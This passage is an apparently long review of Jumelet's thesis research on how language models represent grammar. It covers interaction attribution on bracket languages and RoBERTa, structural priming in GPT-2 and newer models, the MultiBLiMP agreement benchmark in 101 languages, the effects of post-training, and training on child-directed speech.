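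Jumelet and Zuidema trained small LSTMs to distinguish valid strings from strings with one wrong symbol, until the models made no mistakes. In one language, the first two symbols had to be identical and the rest were random. Another consisted of correctly nested brackets of two types, so that "([])" was valid and "([)]" was not. A faithful method should find the strongest interactions between the two matching symbols in the first language, and between each bracket and its partner in the second.

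They measured this with the average relative rank. For a string of $N$ symbols it is

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{I}} \frac{R_{ij}}{N-1}$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of pairs that the rules connect. $R_{ij}$ is the rank of $j$ among all the interactions of $i$, from 0 for the weakest to $N-1$ for the strongest. If a bracket in a string of five symbols has its second-strongest interaction with its partner, that pair scores 3/4, or 0.75. A perfect method scores 1, and random numbers give about 0.5.

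The table shows some of the results, and its column headings give the stand-in. The last two columns are from a later test on English.

| Method | Identical symbols: sampled valid strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type | RoBERTa: zeros | RoBERTa: padding symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 1.00 | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.746 | 0.668 |
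| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.00 | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 0.466 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

The stand-in mattered at least as much as the method. Replacing brackets with zeros, a common choice, gave poor results for every method. Replacing them with the other type of bracket gave three methods perfect or nearly perfect scores, but this stand-in practically gives away the answer, because changing the type of two brackets leaves the string valid only if they are a matching pair. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that nobody knows what the equivalent would be for English. The two Shapley methods scored about 0.99 with stand-ins drawn from valid strings that shared the remaining symbols. This result is more encouraging because it doesn't depend on a property specific to brackets.

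Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail". That is fair for palindromes and for brackets, where the methods' best scores were 0.554 and 0.837. But both methods scored 1.00 on the language with two identical symbols when they had the right stand-in.

The assumption that a perfect model must have learned the rules is also flawed. The researchers made each invalid bracket string by changing a single bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of at least one type. A model could therefore reach 100% accuracy by counting brackets, without matching any pairs. The high scores suggest that this LSTM did match them, but that inference relies on the methods the experiment was supposed to test.

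### From brackets to English

For the test on English, Jumelet and Zuidema used a version of RoBERTa trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable. Nobody knows which rules it follows, so they compared its word interactions with the output of an automatic parser, which links each word to the word it depends on. They assumed that a word should interact most strongly with the word it depends on. Exact Shapley calculations require roughly twice as much computation with each added word, so they used sentences of at most 14 words.

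The best average relative rank was 0.757, for group ablation with a padding symbol as the replacement. This is well above 0.5, but a method that just gave high scores to nearby words would probably beat 0.5 too, because words often depend on a close neighbour. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) partly addresses this concern by finding that interactions in masked models, such as RoBERTa, follow syntactic structure more and distance less than those in left-to-right models.

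Good results on brackets did not predict good results on English. Using zeros as stand-ins worked poorly on brackets but gave some of the best scores on RoBERTa. Group ablation with stand-ins sampled from the training text scored 0.938 on brackets, while a similar approach on RoBERTa scored 0.491, which is no better than chance. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the Attribution Generalisation problem. Another explanation they consider is that the methods worked and RoBERTa uses these dependencies less than expected. The correlation between a sentence's average relative rank and the model's judgement of its acceptability was only 0.14, which fits either explanation.

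### A grammar with 2.5 million rules

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, tried to narrow the gap by making the artificial language much more like English. They derived a probabilistic grammar from 500,000 sentences from books, already parsed by a program. Such a grammar consists of rules like "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", each with a probability. A simple version may encode that "dog" is a noun and "bark" a verb, but not that dogs bark more often than cats. They therefore used an algorithm to split the grammar's 96 categories into 718 finer ones. The resulting grammar had 2.5 million rules, of which 2.22 million just connect a category to a word.

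They generated 7.5 million sentences from this grammar and trained small Transformers on them. Since they knew the true probability of every word, they could calculate the lowest perplexity any model could achieve. A model with the GPT-2 design reached 192.8, about 5% above the optimum of 183.1. Calculating the optimum was so slow that this comparison covers only 1,100 word positions. The best masked model, which used the DeBERTa design, reached 71.1 against an optimum of 63.9.

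The generated text still differs from natural English. The same GPT-2 design reached 115 on the original sentences, so natural text must contain useful cues that the grammar failed to capture.

They then trained a probe to identify parts of speech from DeBERTa's hidden states, and it was right about 90% of the time. To see whether the model relies on this information, they compared the probability the probe assigned to each word's correct part of speech with the difference between the model's probability for the word and its true probability. The correlation was −0.51, so the probe tended to do worse where the model's predictions were further off. They concluded that representing parts of speech is "a prerequisite for competent language model performance", and the thesis repeats this claim.

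A correlation of −0.51 doesn't show that parts of speech are a prerequisite for good predictions, because some words may be hard for both the probe and the model. The researchers' own results suggest this, since the probe also did better on words with a higher true probability, with a correlation of 0.54. They could have checked whether the −0.51 correlation holds among equally probable words. If parts of speech are a prerequisite, the model should also rarely predict well where the probe fails, but a moderate correlation is compatible with many such cases. Even those cases might only mean that the model stores the information in a form the probe can't read. As with monotonicity, erasing the information from the hidden states would be a more direct test.

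Jumelet and Zuidema didn't apply the interaction methods to this grammar, although it is a middle ground between brackets and English. In his thesis, Jumelet calls doing so a natural next step. He has second thoughts about focusing on feature interactions rather than mechanistic methods, but he still thinks the higher-level explanations from attribution are valuable. The bracket models would be an easy place to compare the two approaches, since they are tiny and a researcher could look inside them for a mechanism that counts or matches pairs. Mechanistic interpretability has itself become less ambitious in some places. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted over the past year from trying to explain networks fully towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

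## Structural priming and minimal pairs: grammar read from a model's predictions

People who have just read "The girl gave the boy a book" become slightly more likely to say "The guest threw the lady the pot" than "The guest threw the pot to the lady". Psychologists call this structural priming. The earlier sentence is the prime and the later one is the target. Here both have a double-object structure, while "threw the pot to the lady" has a prepositional-object structure. The prime and target share no nouns or verbs, so the effect seems to come from the structure itself. Psychologists therefore treat priming as evidence that people represent the structure of a sentence separately from its words.

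### Priming in language models

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in language models. If $T_X$ is a target with structure $X$, $P_X$ is a prime with that structure, and $P_Y$ is the same prime reworded in the other structure, the priming effect is

$$\text{PE}(X) = \log P(T_X \mid P_X) - \log P(T_X \mid P_Y)$$

One of their targets was "The professor sent the tea to the band". They compared its probability after "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" with its probability after "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". The effect is positive if the prime with the same structure as the target makes it more probable. Both probabilities are for the same target, so it doesn't matter how common its words or structure are in general. The researchers averaged the effect over ten primes for each target.

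Convincing evidence of structural priming requires a positive effect for both structures, because a positive effect for only one may just reflect a general bias, as with the LSTM that predicted singular verbs by default. For example, if passive primes made every following sentence more probable, the effect would be positive for passive targets and negative for active ones.

The researchers built PRIME-LM, a corpus of about 1.3 million prime-target pairs, by filling in templates. It covers the two structures above as well as active and passive sentences. In the core part of the corpus, the prime and target share no nouns or verbs and contain none that people commonly associate with each other. The small words also differ where possible, with "a" in one sentence and "the" in the other, or "for" in one and "to" in the other. Only the "by" of the passive had to be repeated.

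They tested eleven Transformers from the GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo families. Most showed some priming, but only the two largest GPT-2 models had positive effects for all four structures. With GPT-2 large, the matching prime made the target more probable in 60.5% of cases for active sentences, 81.0% for passives, 65.4% for prepositional objects and 72.1% for double objects. Without priming, we would expect about 50%.

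### Do models just repeat words or meanings?

Repetition clearly plays a part in priming. Priming in GPT-2 large was stronger when the prime and target shared a verb than when they shared all their nouns. For active and double-object targets, it was strongest when the two sentences shared only function words, such as "the". Similar meanings also strengthened priming, though less for prepositional objects.

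This can't be the whole explanation, because the core results still showed priming after the researchers removed nearly all of the overlap. But the check for associated words covered only nouns and verbs, so "for" may still make "to" more probable simply because the two words occur in similar places. A model could also carry over the order of a person and a thing, as in "gave the boy a book", without representing any grammatical phrases. Sinclair and colleagues count such an order as structure, so their definition of "abstract structure" is broader than the one many linguists would use.

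Two further tests had mixed results. In one, the researchers made some phrases longer, as in "A lady with a red bag chased a minister". Priming weakened in several conditions but stayed positive throughout, which suggests that the model carries over more than a fixed sequence of word classes. In the other, the primes were grammatical but nonsensical, such as "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate". The effect then became negative for active and prepositional-object targets. People do show priming after nonsensical sentences, so GPT-2 large seems to separate structure from meaning less well than they do.

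The researchers also placed the prime among short filler sentences such as "you might come", and found that priming was stronger the closer the prime was to the target. When the prime was furthest away, priming almost disappeared for sentences like "gave the boy a book" but remained fairly strong for actives and passives. Priming also grew as the number of matching primes rose from one to five. This evidence is weaker because Sinclair and colleagues always compared those primes with a single non-matching one, and a longer run of similar sentences might make the target more probable whatever its structure.

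### Rarer primes have a stronger effect

In people, an unusual prime has more effect than an ordinary one. A popular explanation is that people learn from their prediction errors, so a surprising sentence changes their expectations more. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) tested for this pattern in GPT-2 large and in newer Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters. They used only the double-object and prepositional-object sentences.

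They found it in two forms. Primes had stronger effects when the model assigned them a lower probability, and when their verb appeared in a structure it occurs in less readily. For example, if a model assigns a higher probability to "gave the ball to the boy", then "gave the boy the ball" is the stronger prime.

Simple copying could produce something similar. If a model just added ten percentage points to the probability of whichever structure it saw last, a probability of 10% would double but one of 80% would barely change. A measure based on log probabilities would therefore show more priming for the rarer structure. But this kind of copying would treat all double-object primes alike, and the researchers still found stronger effects from less probable primes when they analysed the two structures separately. This is good evidence against the simplest repetition account, though not against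 every version of it.

Priming in the models only partly resembles priming in people. Shared words were the strongest predictor of priming, and shared prepositions were among the most important, but repeating prepositions has little effect in experiments with people. Double objects also primed the models more strongly, while people usually show the opposite. Together, the factors explained only about a quarter of the variation in priming.

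It is also unclear why the models show the pattern. Their weights didn't change while they read the prime, so they weren't learning from errors in the way the theory about people requires. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the pattern from human text, which contains traces of it. In the thesis, Jumelet proposes using filtered corpus training to test such ideas and find out which patterns in the training text produce priming.

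### Agreement in 101 languages

Priming tests are hard to build for many languages, because each needs pairs of structures with the same meaning. Minimal pairs are easier to scale up. Comparing probabilities within a pair also avoids the problem that a grammatical sentence about something strange can be less probable than an ungrammatical one about something ordinary. As *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains, probability can reveal grammaticality when both sentences carry the same message, however unlikely the message.

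For MultiBLiMP 1.0, Jumelet and colleagues generated 128,321 such pairs automatically. They drew on two existing resources. Universal Dependencies is a collection of sentences with annotated grammatical relations, and UniMorph lists word forms with labels such as "plural" or "third person". The program works in four steps:

1. It finds a subject and its verb in a real sentence.
2. It checks whether the language requires the two to agree. In the Dutch data, a plural subject before its verb takes a plural verb 98.9% of the time. In Turkish the figure is 16.1%, because a singular verb is also correct there, so the program discards this condition. It does so whenever a statistical test shows that the rate is below 90%.
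3. It replaces the verb with a form that breaks agreement in number, person or gender, turning "The boys walk" into "The boys walks".
4. It keeps at most 100 pairs for each condition, chosen to vary the words, the distance between subject and verb, and any distracting nouns.

The second step keeps uncertain cases. In 14 of the 101 languages, no kind of agreement clearly passed the test, and the team could only spot-check the results. Some low scores may therefore come from faults in the test.

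The team evaluated 42 models, and the table shows the percentage of correct choices for some of them. Guessing would give 50%. "Rare" languages are the 60% with the least text on the web, and "common" languages are the 10% with the most. "Base" models have only learned to predict text, while "chat" models were also trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Rare | Middle | Common | English | All |
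|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat | 73.1 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 85.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B, base | 74.4 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 99.5 | 82.7 |
| Goldfish (70 languages only) | 88.0 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 93.8 |

The Goldfish models have only 125 million parameters, and each is trained on a single language. They averaged 93.8% on the 70 languages they cover, against 93.2% for Gemma and 92.6% for Llama. They were significantly better than every other model on 14 languages, many of which have little text. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that speakers of such languages may be better served by regional models than by a huge multilingual model in which their language has only a small share. The minimal pairs support this well for agreement, but they don't test whether such a small model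 can do anything useful with the language.

Some errors had little to do with grammar. Models process words in pieces, and they did worse when the correct verb form split into more pieces than the incorrect one. Surprisingly, a longer distance between subject and verb did not reduce their confidence in the correct form.

High scores on agreement also don't guarantee other grammatical knowledge. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple", noting that the Goldfish models average 95.8% on European languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a set of minimal pairs for polarity items, is a harder test in some languages. Six models averaged 87.5% on its Greek pairs, compared with 98.6% on Greek agreement. In Icelandic they averaged 66.7% on polarity items and 86.4% on agreement, though the polarity figure comes from only 47 pairs.

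### What happens when you ask the model

Chat models' lower scores led to a separate study. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of models from six families on MultiBLiMP. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The table shows the average score for the largest model in each family. The last column divides the drop in score after post-training by how far the base models scored above chance.

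| Text available on the web (tokens) | Languages | Base | Post-trained | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 13% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 18% |

Chen and Jumelet say that post-training harms languages with little text the most. The group with the least text lost the most proportionally but the least in percentage points, because it had little to lose. Individual sentence pairs support the claim better. Among pairs on which the base model was equally confident, the odds of an error after post-training were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in that group than in the group with the most text.

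The loss varied greatly between families. Gemma 4 fell from 85.6% to 76.1%, and after post-training it gave a higher probability to "The points system act as a guide" than to the version with "acts". Qwen 3.5 lost only about one point. The developers haven't published their post-training methods, so nobody can tell which part is responsible. Some of the loss may come from the test, because the post-trained models were given each sentence inside their chat format and the base models were given it alone. The MultiBLiMP team had tried different chat formats for Gemma 3 without improvement, which makes the format less likely to be the full explanation.

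Chen and Jumelet also asked the models directly which of two sentences was grammatical, telling them to answer only "1" or "2". Post-trained models averaged 69.6% this way and 78.3% when the researchers compared the two sentences' probabilities instead. Llama 3 scored 57.3% with direct questions and 79.2% with probabilities, so its probabilities distinguish many sentence pairs that its answers do not.

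In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and others asked models whether sentences were grammatical and found accuracy near chance, with a bias towards "yes". Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy replied that answering such a question takes skills besides grammar, and the Llama result supports them. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) makes a similar point about children, who use language skilfully long before they can judge sentences explicitly.

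Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to detect in languages with little text. Chen and Jumelet explain that the models' probabilities are close to chance in these languages, so there is little knowledge that could be hidden. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the gap between the two methods was 22.8 points for the languages with the most text and 3.5 for those with the least. But in the largest model, the gaps were 3.8 and 4.7 points respectively, so the claim that only high-resource languages show the gap fits small models better than large ones.

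A short introduction in the language being tested, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German"), raised the average for post-trained models from 78.3% to 80.6%, with larger gains for languages with little text. An English introduction raised it to 80.1%, so naming the language may account for much of the benefit.

A wrong answer to a question about grammar therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammar. Comparing models by their answers is also risky, since models with similar probability scores ranged from about 55% to 82% when asked. But probabilities don't always give the higher score. Gemma 4 scored 82.3% when asked and 76.1% on probabilities, so it is worth using both methods where possible. Chen and Jumelet turned off the models' reasoning mode, and models may do better with it on.

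### Word frequency and child-directed language

The choice of test words can also change the result. An influential 2021 study found that a model trained on 5 million words of speech to children could match a model trained on 30 billion words of other text on grammar. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues trained new models on child-directed speech and on equal amounts of Wikipedia text, in English, French and German.

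Existing tests gave conflicting results on whether child-directed speech or Wikipedia was the better training data. On one English test set, the left-to-right model trained on child-directed speech scored 76% and its Wikipedia counterpart 69%. On another, both scored 61%, and on a set of agreement pairs the Wikipedia model scored 71% and the child-directed speech model 60%. Part of the problem was vocabulary, since a model may fail on a sentence containing "surgeon" just because it has rarely seen the word.

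The researchers therefore wrote new agreement pairs using only words that occurred in both training texts, including common and rare ones. They made two versions, one for each text, with words chosen according to their frequency in that text. The Wikipedia models scored higher in all three languages on both versions, even with words chosen to suit the child-directed models. In French, for example, the Wikipedia models scored 86% on those words, while the child-directed models scored 78%. Choosing words by their frequency in Wikipedia instead lowered the French child-directed score to 67%.

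With the control, the mixed results became consistent, but only for agreement, where models trained on Wikipedia were already ahead. The earlier advantage of child-directed speech came partly from sentences with questions, which make up 40% of the English child-directed text but aren't tested by the new pairs. The type of text may affect how models learn meaning differently from how they learn grammar. In a later study of verb learning, *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on speech were less affected by disrupted syntax than models trained on writing, whether the speech was addressed to children or to adults.

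### What models can tell linguists

Jumelet sees several uses for such results. If linguists propose an abstraction and a model trained only on text forms a similar one, he takes this as a sign that the proposal may be correct. Researchers can also use models to find hypotheses to test on people. He cites the work on agreement by Lakretz and others, and a 2024 study that used priming in models to investigate priming in people, measured through eye movements and brain activity. Finally, researchers can use models to study what a learner could acquire from a given text, because they can control a model's input far more tightly than a child's.

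These uses need different amounts of evidence. If a model forms an abstraction, the abstraction helps to predict text, but people might not need it. Jumelet cautions that models learn only from what people produce. This matters for priming because production and comprehension do not always follow the same pattern there.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a more basic objection, quoted by Lupyan, that language models only manipulate the form of language, "with neither understanding nor communicative intent". If so, it is hard to see why a model's behaviour should tell us anything about human speakers. Even *Mission* (2024), which defends models as tools for linguistics, accepts that they learn and produce language through fundamentally different processes than people do.

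Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that models should not be dismissed as linguistically uninteresting just because they are statistical and learn from strings of words, like the much simpler models before them. The best reply may be Jumelet's proposal to use models as a source of hypotheses to test in experiments with people. If a hypothesis succeeds in such an experiment, the human evidence supports it whether or not the model understands anything. The objection is stronger when no such experiment follows and the model's behaviour is the only evidence about people.
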